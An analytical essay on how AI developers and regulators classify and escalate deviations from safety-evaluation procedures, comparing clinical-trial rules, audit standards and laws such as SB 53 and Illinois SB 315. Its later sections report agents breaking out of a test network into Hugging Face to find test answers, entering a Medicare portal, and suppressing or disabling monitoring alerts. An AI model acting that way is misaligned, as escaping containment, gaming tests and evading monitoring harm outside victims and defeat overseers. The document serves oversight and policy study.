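In a drug trial, the investigator reports all known deviations to the sponsor and flags the important ones. The sponsor then records its own decision on whether each deviation was important. The FDA recommends that investigators report important deviations to the ethics board when they identify them, where possible, and that the board review them as soon as it can. Minor deviations can usually wait, so the board receives far fewer immediate reports.

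The sponsor often has a financial stake in the trial, which gives it a conflict of interest when it classifies deviations. Trials limit this conflict, but do not remove it, by having the sponsor commit to criteria early and by sending important cases to a board with some independence. Under the ICH guideline, only board members who are independent of both the investigator and the sponsor should vote. Galuchie and colleagues also recommend a check within the sponsor's team, in which someone other than the person who identified the deviation confirms its class.

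An AI developer could copy this division of work. Its evaluation team would report and flag deviations, as investigators do, and a separate compliance office would classify them. Both groups would work for the same company, whereas in a clinical trial the investigator often works at a hospital and the sponsor is a drug company, so the third role matters more for an AI developer. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could plausibly fill that role. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports, and that it approves the choice of reviewers.

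Copying the trial system would also speed up escalation. Staff would tell the reviewer about a listed deviation as soon as they identified it, and the investigation could follow. Anthropic's rule requires a deviation to be substantiated before the reviewer is told.

### A worked list for a dangerous-capability evaluation

Suppose that before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. This criterion is close to one of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy. The result will determine which safeguards the model needs.

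To find the critical factors, the developer can ask what would make the result useless for that decision, and what could make the test itself dangerous. Each factor then leads to at least one important deviation:

| Critical factor | Important deviation | Deviation to log only |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is as capable as the released one | Training the model further after the tests and releasing it without new ones | Recording the wrong version number in one file |
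| Testers draw out close to the model's full ability | Omitting an elicitation technique that the plan requires | Drawing 98 answers to each question instead of 100 |
| The tests measure the ability in question | Replacing a test or changing its pass mark without approval | Correcting a spelling mistake in a question |
| The result stays valid until the next test | Exceeding the planned limit on compute, or having no sound estimate of the safety buffer | Finishing a few days late but within the compute limit |
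| The people who approve the release see all the results | Releasing the model before they have the results, or withholding unfavourable ones | Sending a complete report in the wrong format |
| The test does not endanger anyone | Giving people outside the test team access to a model without its filters | Renewing an authorised tester's paperwork a day late |

The elicitation row shows why a list should not treat every shortfall in a technique alike. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of success, a tester who draws 100 answers will see at least one success about 63.4% of the time. The chance is 62.7% with 98 answers and 1% with only one. Drawing two answers too few therefore barely changes the result, but leaving out repeated sampling altogether can hide a dangerous ability.

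The plan also needs a rule for repeated deviations. For example, a third logged deviation of the same kind in one round of tests could count as important, as could a second late round in a row.

Under this list, Anthropic would have logged the three-day delay. If effective compute were quadrupling every six months, it would grow only about 2% in three days, which is negligible next to a sixfold buffer. A second late round would have gone to the reviewer, who could have asked whether the interval was too short.

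Using the substitute autonomy tests would have counted as an important deviation, because Anthropic replaced specified tests without a formal amendment. Its belief that the new tests were better would not have changed the classification, though it would have been a good argument to give the reviewer, who might have approved the change within a day. Writing the list would also have required deciding whether replacing a placeholder task needed approval, so Anthropic could have settled that question earlier.

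Under the second view, the importance of the missing elicitation techniques depends on what the plan required. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for methods close to the company's best but let the testers choose the techniques. A plan written under the second view would have named best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting if the developer considered them essential. Omitting either would then have been an important deviation, however far the model seemed to be from the threshold.

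The missing buffer would also have been an important deviation, but escalating it in every round would have achieved little, because Anthropic's testers could not have avoided it with the techniques they had. The FDA tells sponsors to develop feasible procedures for this reason. The right response would have been to escalate the problem once and then amend the procedure, which makes Anthropic's decision to reword this rule look more reasonable.

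So the reviewer would probably have heard promptly about three of the four shortfalls, all of which Anthropic judged to pose minimal risk. Both classifications can be defended, because Anthropic estimated how much danger the shortfalls had added, while the list covers deviations that could have weakened the evidence for such an estimate. I would use the list to decide what to escalate, since a reassuring estimate is least useful when the evidence behind it is in doubt.

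Three notices in about a year would hardly have overloaded a board.

However, anyone who writes such a list today already knows about the four shortfalls. A developer writing a list in 2023 might have left out the buffer, because it would presumably have expected its testers to be able to establish one.

### An employee's list of serious violations

A much shorter list already exists for Anthropic's policy. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of the company's technical staff who was giving his own views, wrote it in a forum comment after Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. He had earlier said that a severe or willful violation of the policy would lead him to quit, and a reader asked what would count as one. He gave five illustrative examples:

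- going ahead on the argument that a model adds little to existing risk, without the approval of the board and the Trust
- violating the commitments on pausing and safety measures that apply when Anthropic is in the lead
- knowingly including misleading content in a Risk Report
- redacting too much from the Risk Reports that external reviewers see
- retaliating against someone who reports noncompliance.

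These examples mostly concern honest reporting and proper approval. They overlap with the worked list on withheld results and missing approvals, but none concerns the quality of a test. A developer could run a badly flawed evaluation and report it honestly without committing any of the five deviations. None of the 2024 shortfalls clearly matches an example. The substitute autonomy tests come closest because they also raised a question about approval.

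The difference arises partly because Hatfield-Dodds was describing conduct bad enough to make an employee consider leaving. A board should hear about problems well before that point, so his list is a reasonable set of the worst cases but too short to serve as the threshold for escalation.

The word "knowingly" is also a problem in a list used to decide what to escalate. To apply it, someone has to establish what the report's writers knew, which takes time, and the writers may deny knowing. A Risk Report that is misleading by accident can lead to the same bad decision as one that is knowingly misleading. Trial staff classify a deviation without first deciding who was at fault. A developer could do the same and consider intent later, when it decides on discipline.

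### Fast-changing procedures and unforeseen failures

AI developers change their procedures so often that a list of important deviations could soon be out of date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. Anthropic says it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in the May version to match the threat more closely. A trial sponsor, by contrast, should have a complete protocol before the study begins and normally needs approval to change it.

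This objection is strong against a single list for a company's whole policy, but weaker against a list for each evaluation. Trial sponsors write a new protocol for each study, and a developer's list would likewise only have to last for one round of tests. Its critical factors would also change more slowly than the items under them. For example, testers will probably need to draw out a model's full ability for as long as capability evaluations exist, even if they replace best-of-N with a better method.

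A harder problem arises if the developer cannot specify the evaluation at all. Anthropic says it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, so its recommendations for the industry call for strong arguments that a model is safe and leave developers free to choose how to make them. If a developer has not committed to any particular test, skipping one is not a deviation. The second view therefore requires developers to write an evaluation plan before each round, even if their general policy remains flexible.

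Developers can update their lists, as trial sponsors do, but they could also remove a deviation from the list just before making it. Hatfield-Dodds argues that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions". They are different under the written rule, but an update can still defeat the purpose of committing early. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the 2026 rewrite, welcomes Anthropic's openness about abandoning earlier commitments, especially compared with silently changing the policy right before a release. A sensible rule would be to date and publish every change to the list, and to apply each change only to evaluations that have not yet begun.

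A list also misses failures that its writers did not foresee. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed to cover its human feedback platforms. An item about filters on public products would not have included this failure. A broader item about any unfiltered access outside the test team might have, but only if its writers had thought of contractors or happened to choose general enough words.

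The usual remedy is to add a general clause. The FDA lists its examples under the broader ICH definition, so a deviation can be important even if it is not on the list. Galuchie and colleagues advise a trial team that finds such a deviation to consider adding it to the plan. An AI developer could likewise treat any unlisted deviation as important if it might significantly affect the evidence for a release decision or someone's safety.

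This is a large concession to the first view, because someone has to decide what "might significantly affect" means after the deviation, when they know whom the answer will embarrass. Even the listed items require some judgment. The FDA refers to "key" eligibility criteria and "important" laboratory assessments, and people may disagree about which ones qualify. Protocol writers can settle many of these disagreements before the trial, but not all.

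Still, a developer could restrict that judgment by letting staff add to the list during an evaluation but not downgrade a listed deviation without the independent reviewer's consent. This would be stricter than Galuchie and colleagues, who allow important deviations to become non-important later. The developer would then use its own judgment mainly for deviations it had not foreseen, and could not use it to excuse a failure it had already called important.

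## Third view: the law sets the line by harm

On the third view, lawmakers should set the threshold instead of letting each developer list the deviations it considers important. They should base it on the harm that an event causes or threatens. For example, a developer would have to tell the government if one of its models caused a death, even if its staff had followed every written procedure. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules of roughly this kind.

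### The case for a trigger based on harm

Regulators have few people who can judge whether a flawed evaluation matters. California's AI safety law came into force in January 2026. A month later the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was still building a programme to hold AI companies to account, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes his plans to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists". A team of that size could not review every late test at every developer.

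Even a developer can struggle to find out what happened. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for similar behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the search used about 7,000 graphics processors, cost more than $500,000 a day and could last months. If developers have to report only serious harm, the regulator gets few cases and can spend time on each.

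Harm also tends to leave evidence outside the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A developer that hides a harmful event therefore risks being contradicted by the victim, while the only evidence of a skipped evaluation may be in the developer's own records.

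A third advantage is that the trigger does not depend on the developer's opinion or on how much it has promised. Suppose one developer promises 100 tests before each release, another promises 10, and both skip a tenth of them. If they had to report every deviation, the more thorough developer would report ten and the other one. A duty to report harm does not punish a company for making detailed promises.

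### What developers have to report

California's law is called SB 53. It requires frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

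- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

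If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

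Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments limited some of the other categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Even if criminals copied the weights of a developer's most dangerous model, the rule on weights would not require a report until someone was hurt.

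The European rule on theft is stricter. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide published by the AI evaluation group METR, signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The guide lists theft of weights among the serious cybersecurity breaches they must report within five days.

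New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires more detailed safety frameworks than California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | What still requires judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or bodily injury after unauthorised access to weights or loss of control | 15 days | Whether the event caused the injury |
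| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days | "Foreseeable", "material", "materially contribute" |
| SB 53 | Deception that subverts the developer's controls | 15 days | "Deceptive", "materially increased" |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | "Imminent", "serious" |
| RAISE Act | Incidents similar to those in SB 53 | 72 hours | Probably much the same |
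| EU Code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | "Serious" |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | "Serious" |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Whether the model was responsible |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | "Serious" |

The law still requires judgments of importance, as the last column shows. Even a death can be hard to classify, for example if someone made the poison after consulting a model and three textbooks. The developer would have to decide whether the model materially contributed, and whether its answers were already public in a "substantially similar form", because SB 53 does not count risks from such information as catastrophic. If the developer decides that the event does not qualify, it files no report. A victim, like any member of the public,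 can still report the event, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to review reports from the public.

The numerical limits are clearer, but they can put similar amounts of harm in different categories. On the most natural reading, an autonomous cyberattack that causes $1.1 billion in damage is a catastrophic risk that has materialised, while one that causes $900 million is not. Auditors avoid this problem by using a percentage only as a starting point.

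California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so developers that monitor their models badly also get more time to report. Industry groups objected that a company may not know all the facts by the deadline, but SB 53 lets developers amend their reports. Under the EU Code, developers must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

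The public may learn little from critical safety incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year, starting in 2027.

### Punishable but not reportable

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer doesn't, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. But the developer doesn't have to report a violation unless it leads to a critical safety incident.

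| | Critical safety incident | No critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer broke its framework** | Reportable and punishable | Punishable only |
| **Developer followed its framework** | Reportable only | Neither |

Most of the deviations described so far would be punishable, but companies would not have to report them. If SB 53 had applied to Anthropic in 2024, for example, the company would not have had to report any of its four shortfalls, because none of them hurt anyone or involved a deceptive model.

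The statute has no exemption for trivial failures. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked lawmakers to focus enforcement on "material failures to comply" and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation, but the enacted law does neither. Fines depend on severity, and $1 million is the maximum, so the groups exaggerated when they complained that the bill imposed a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error. An evaluation that finishes three days late could violate the law, but the fine would presumably be tiny, and the Attorney General would probably not sue.

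California therefore does have a materiality threshold for deviations, but it applies at the end of the process, when the Attorney General decides whether to sue and a court sets the fine. Having outsiders make this judgment is an advantage over letting the developer decide, though they can only judge deviations they have heard about.

The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. Suppose skipping a test avoids a delay worth $10 million and the Attorney General has a 5% chance of finding out. The expected fine is then at most $50,000. Even the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill would have raised it only to $500,000. The total fine could be much higher if a court counted one lapse as many violations, but the statute does not define a single violation. Damage to a company's reputation is probably a stronger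 deterrent than the fine.

SB 53 may even discourage companies from disclosing their shortfalls. Anthropic published its four shortfalls when its policy was voluntary. A large developer that published a similar list today would give the Attorney General evidence of four violations, and the statute does not guarantee a lower fine for companies that report their own violations. The Attorney General might well be lenient, but a cautious lawyer would probably still advise disclosing less.

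Employees can fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, even a minor one, to the Attorney General. Kodama and Chen note that general labour law extends similar protection to all employees in California. Large developers must also give risk staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and share their disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. A board might therefore hear about a minor deviation that the company never had to report to the state. But the Assembly committee points out that the bill's own protections do not cover contractors, including outside auditors and the testers who try to break a model's safeguards.

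### What the false-statement rule adds

SB 53 prohibits large developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance with their own frameworks. It also prohibits all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. Because the statement must be reasonable as well as sincere, a developer has a reason to keep records of why it believed what it said.

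Suppose a developer announces that it followed a framework requiring testers to collect 100 answers to each question. The announcement is false whether they collected 98 answers or one, and either lapse violates the duty to comply with the framework. But only the larger lapse is likely to make the announcement materially false, and therefore unlawful.

SB 53 does not define "materially". A court could borrow the "total mix" test from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, but it would have to replace the reasonable investor with someone else, since the statute protects the public.

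A developer can't easily avoid the rule by keeping quiet. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Leaving out a serious deviation could make those summaries misleading. Between releases, a developer can more easily say nothing, so the rule matters most for deviations that affect a launch.

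### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI had placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

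OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It believed the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests, and that OpenAI's internal experts had confirmed the finding. But it admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report that accompanied the model.

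The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

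The critics' point about timing is well supported. Anthropic also relied on ambiguous wording to defend its substitute autonomy tests in 2024. In both cases the company interpreted its own rule after it had a reason to prefer one interpretation, although that interpretation may still have been correct.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to comply. If a court adopted the Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI could therefore be liable for releasing the model without the safeguards, even if its public claim of compliance was lawful because it was reasonable and made in good faith.

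The reporting rules did not help here, because nobody alleged that the model had caused a critical safety incident. Outsiders discovered the possible deviation by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published. That comparison could not have revealed a deviation involving a test or safeguard that neither document mentioned.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did cause harm, so it is a better test of the reporting rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. According to KQED, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

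Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the company's discovery of the attack to July 20. OpenAI told the public the next day, and a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Infobae.

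OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack to California. It had clearly lost control of its models, but there are no reports of death or injury. An autonomous cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion.

The rule on deception is harder to dismiss. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED writes that it does. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the attack as evidence that agents can now "work around technical controls". But a model can exploit a software flaw without deceiving anyone, so whether the rule applies depends on whether the agents also concealed what they were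 doing. If they did, and if their behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI's report was due by August 4, 15 days after it discovered the attack.

The answer is clearer under the EU Code. An autonomous break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the report would have been due five days after discovery, on July 25. The Code may not have applied, however, because one of the models was unreleased and the AI Act's safety requirements apply to companies with models deployed in the EU. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. If it had been, and the attack had met a definition similar to California's, OpenAI would have had until July 23 to report it.

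A later disclosure fits the deception rule better. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were apparently in ordinary use, so the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the agents' methods were deceptive and whether those methods had materially increased a catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about both questions, and a harm-based trigger is supposed to avoid that kind of disagreement.

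### The Medicare portal

The Straits Times (October 2026) reports another case in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches...*. On June 18, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 12 weeks after the access.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report of this event either. As with Hugging Face, OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this apparently caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage. The deception rule would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, the event could count as a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to fundamental rights, depending partly on what the agents saw or changed.

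The Code's deadlines are useful for comparison, even though the Code is European and the portal is Australian. OpenAI told the Australian government 10 to 40 days after learning of the access, depending on when in August it found out. This is longer than the EU's 5 days for a serious breach or New York's 72 hours. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it found out on August 26 or later.

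The more important delay came earlier, when OpenAI did not notice that the agents had accessed the portal about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If it had noticed at the time, it could have fixed its test environment and perhaps prevented the attack. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because reporting deadlines start only when the developer discovers the event. This is a strong argument for treating a monitoring failure as important even if no harm has followed.

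### Enforcement under older laws

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by October 1. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the whole industry, and attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information about the attack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

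California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53, but some of the allegations resemble SB 53's rules. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. These claims are unproven, and breaching an internal policy would not necessarily breach the published framework that SB 53 makes binding.

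The older laws may be more useful to the state. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. SB 53's penalty section allows only fines of up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was spending every two days on computing for its own review.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53's rule on loss of control would not have required OpenAI to report any of these cases unless someone was injured. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. A company spokesperson responds in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The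 public cannot easily check the comparison with other labs. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the other labs' silence did not mean they had none.

California could close much of this gap by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, however little damage it does. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents, and applying it would require less judgment than applying the "materially increased catastrophic risk" standard. OpenAI might have had to file about a hundred reports in 2026, which is a lot for a small office to review but far easier to handle than a log of every late test. But the rule would not have covered Anthropic's missing elicitation techniques or the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. A regulator would need a separate right to see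 the developer's compliance records to learn of deviations like these before anyone is hurt.

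## Fourth view: outsiders classify from a complete record

Under the fourth view, the developer records every deviation and gives the whole record to someone with no stake in the launch, who decides which deviations matter. Under the first three views, the developer makes the first decision about a deviation, by judging its importance, writing the list of important ones, or working out whether an event meets a legal definition.

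### The case for handing over everything

Suppose a developer logs 500 deviations in a year and escalates five to its board. The board can judge whether those five deserved its time, but it never sees the other 495. Directors will therefore soon notice if staff escalate too much, but may never notice if they escalate too little. Someone who reads the whole log can correct both errors.

A complete record also lets outsiders see patterns. FDA reviewers may consider both the number and the types of deviations when they decide how far to trust a trial, and frequent lapses in safety reporting concern them. An outsider who read the logs of several AI developers could notice that one company reports a type of deviation to its board while another classifies it as minor.

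FASB's point that the judge needs all the facts is no obstacle here, because the developer gives them to the outsider.

### How auditors keep their own list

Under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the auditor of a US public company sets its own materiality level when it plans the audit and does not have to accept the company's opinion of what is material. This level is a sum of money that applies to the financial statements as a whole. The auditor also sets a lower amount for individual accounts, called tolerable misstatement, to allow for errors it won't find and small errors that add up.

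The auditor then lists every error found, except those that are "clearly trivial". This category is much narrower than "immaterial". If the auditor defines it by a dollar amount, the amount has to be so low that errors below it could not be material even in combination.

For example, an auditor might set materiality at $5 million for a company that earns $100 million before tax, and treat errors below $250,000 as trivial. Ten errors of $400,000 would all go on the list, although each is less than a tenth of materiality. If they all overstate profit, they total $4 million, which leaves a margin of only $1 million for errors the auditor missed. The auditor would probably press the company to correct some of the ten.

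The audit committee receives the list of errors the company has not corrected. Either the auditor or the managers explain why they consider these errors immaterial, and the directors can then disagree.

Reports of likely illegal acts can go further up, to the full board and the SEC. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds such an act must make sure the audit committee knows about it unless it is "clearly inconsequential". This applies even if the sum is immaterial. The auditor must report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, senior managers have not taken proper remedial action, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard opinion because of that failure. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must give the SEC its own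 report within another business day, even if it resigns.

AI developers could copy most of this. An outside reviewer could set a "clearly trivial" level for safety deviations, which might cover little more than misspelt file names. Adding up the rest would be harder, because accounting errors are all measured in dollars and safety deviations have no common unit. A reviewer can combine two faults that reduce the same safety buffer, but has no obvious way to combine a late test with an unlocked server room.

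### A flag that the regulator can overrule

In a drug trial, the sponsor classifies deviations first and the regulator can check its work. The FDA asks sponsors to discuss the important deviations in the main text of the study report and to list the affected participants in an appendix, sorted by trial site. It also asks for a data file of all deviations that records whether the sponsor considered each one important. The agency says the file will help it confirm whether deviations significantly affected data quality.

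The flag makes it easy for a reviewer to disagree with the sponsor's classification. Suppose a hospital missed 60 blood tests and the sponsor marked all 60 as not important. A reviewer can sort the file by site, find the cluster and ask whether the tests were there to protect participants. If the sponsor had submitted only the deviations it considered important, the reviewer would have had no reason to ask.

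A developer could keep a similar file for each round of evaluations. Each row would need the date, the procedure, what staff did instead, the result it affected, and the developer's classification with a reason.

But the FDA also decides whether the company may sell the drug, and enough serious deviations can lead it to conclude that a study was not adequate and well controlled. Illinois and California do not approve frontier models before release, so a developer that marked too few deviations as important would risk less than a drug company that did the same.

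### Audits under state law

Illinois has come closest to putting the fourth view into law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Those rules require a developer to comply with its own framework, so a deviation from the framework also violates the law.

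The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the Act. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any "material deviations" and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

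The Act does not define "material". It requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which could bring in the accountants' concept of materiality, but auditors would still have to decide who takes the place of the investor. The Act is also unclear about smaller deviations. After covering material deviations, it calls for "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". This probably means any material deviation, though an auditor could reasonably read it as covering all deviations.

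The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report itself, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some. But the audit provisions don't clearly entitle officials to an unredacted copy, and the auditor has no duty like the one in Section 10A to bypass its client and report to the government.

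A developer that redacts a material deviation may be hiding evidence against itself. According to Morrison Foerster, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include failing to comply with a framework. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, which should discourage the most blatant abuses. Outsiders may also learn of a deviation late, because one that happens just after an audit could wait a year for the next audit, plus 30 days for publication.

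California regulates auditors without requiring developers to hire one. Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) allows only registered auditors to audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report the results and say whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, if the audit covers them. For each deficiency, the auditor should recommend reasonable remedies where appropriate.

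AB 1405 has no materiality threshold for deficiencies, so the auditor's report should cover small ones too. The auditor must also disclose any material gaps in its evidence or access, which would help a reader judge how complete the record was. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, according to Senator McNerney's office.

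### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on September 12, 2026, to admit them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Six METR employees had moved into Anthropic by October 15. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in most cases, model architecture. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

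With this access, METR could read a nearly complete record, and "company practices" is broad enough to include deviations. However, METR has only a right to publish, which is weaker than an auditor's duty to report. If it learned of a serious deviation and said nothing, it would apparently break no rule.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims about its models, for example that training did not encourage them to subvert their developers' intentions. Because the claims are about models, Apollo might not check whether staff followed procedures.

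Apollo's terms also let it publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo has independent proof, although Apollo can report a refusal to attest. An evaluator would probably first hear about an unrecorded shortcut in conversation, and independent proof of it may not exist.

Researchers have proposed reviews that deal with procedures more directly. In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Under proposals for frontier AI audits, auditors would also use confidential information to verify the developer's safety claims. Each audit would be assigned one of four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks. The level reflects how thoroughly the auditor looked, but the auditor would still need a separate standard for deciding which deviations matter.

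| Arrangement | Content of the report | Recipient | Standard of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Uncorrected errors that are not clearly trivial, and likely illegal acts | Audit committee, and sometimes the board and the SEC | The auditor's own materiality level |
| FDA draft guidance | All deviations, with the sponsor's flag | FDA | Might significantly affect the data or participants |
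| Illinois SB 315 | Substantial compliance, material deviations, internal controls | Developer, with a redacted copy for the state and the public | "Material", without a definition |
| California AB 1405 | Results, deficiencies, adherence to protocols, gaps in access | The audited company | None |
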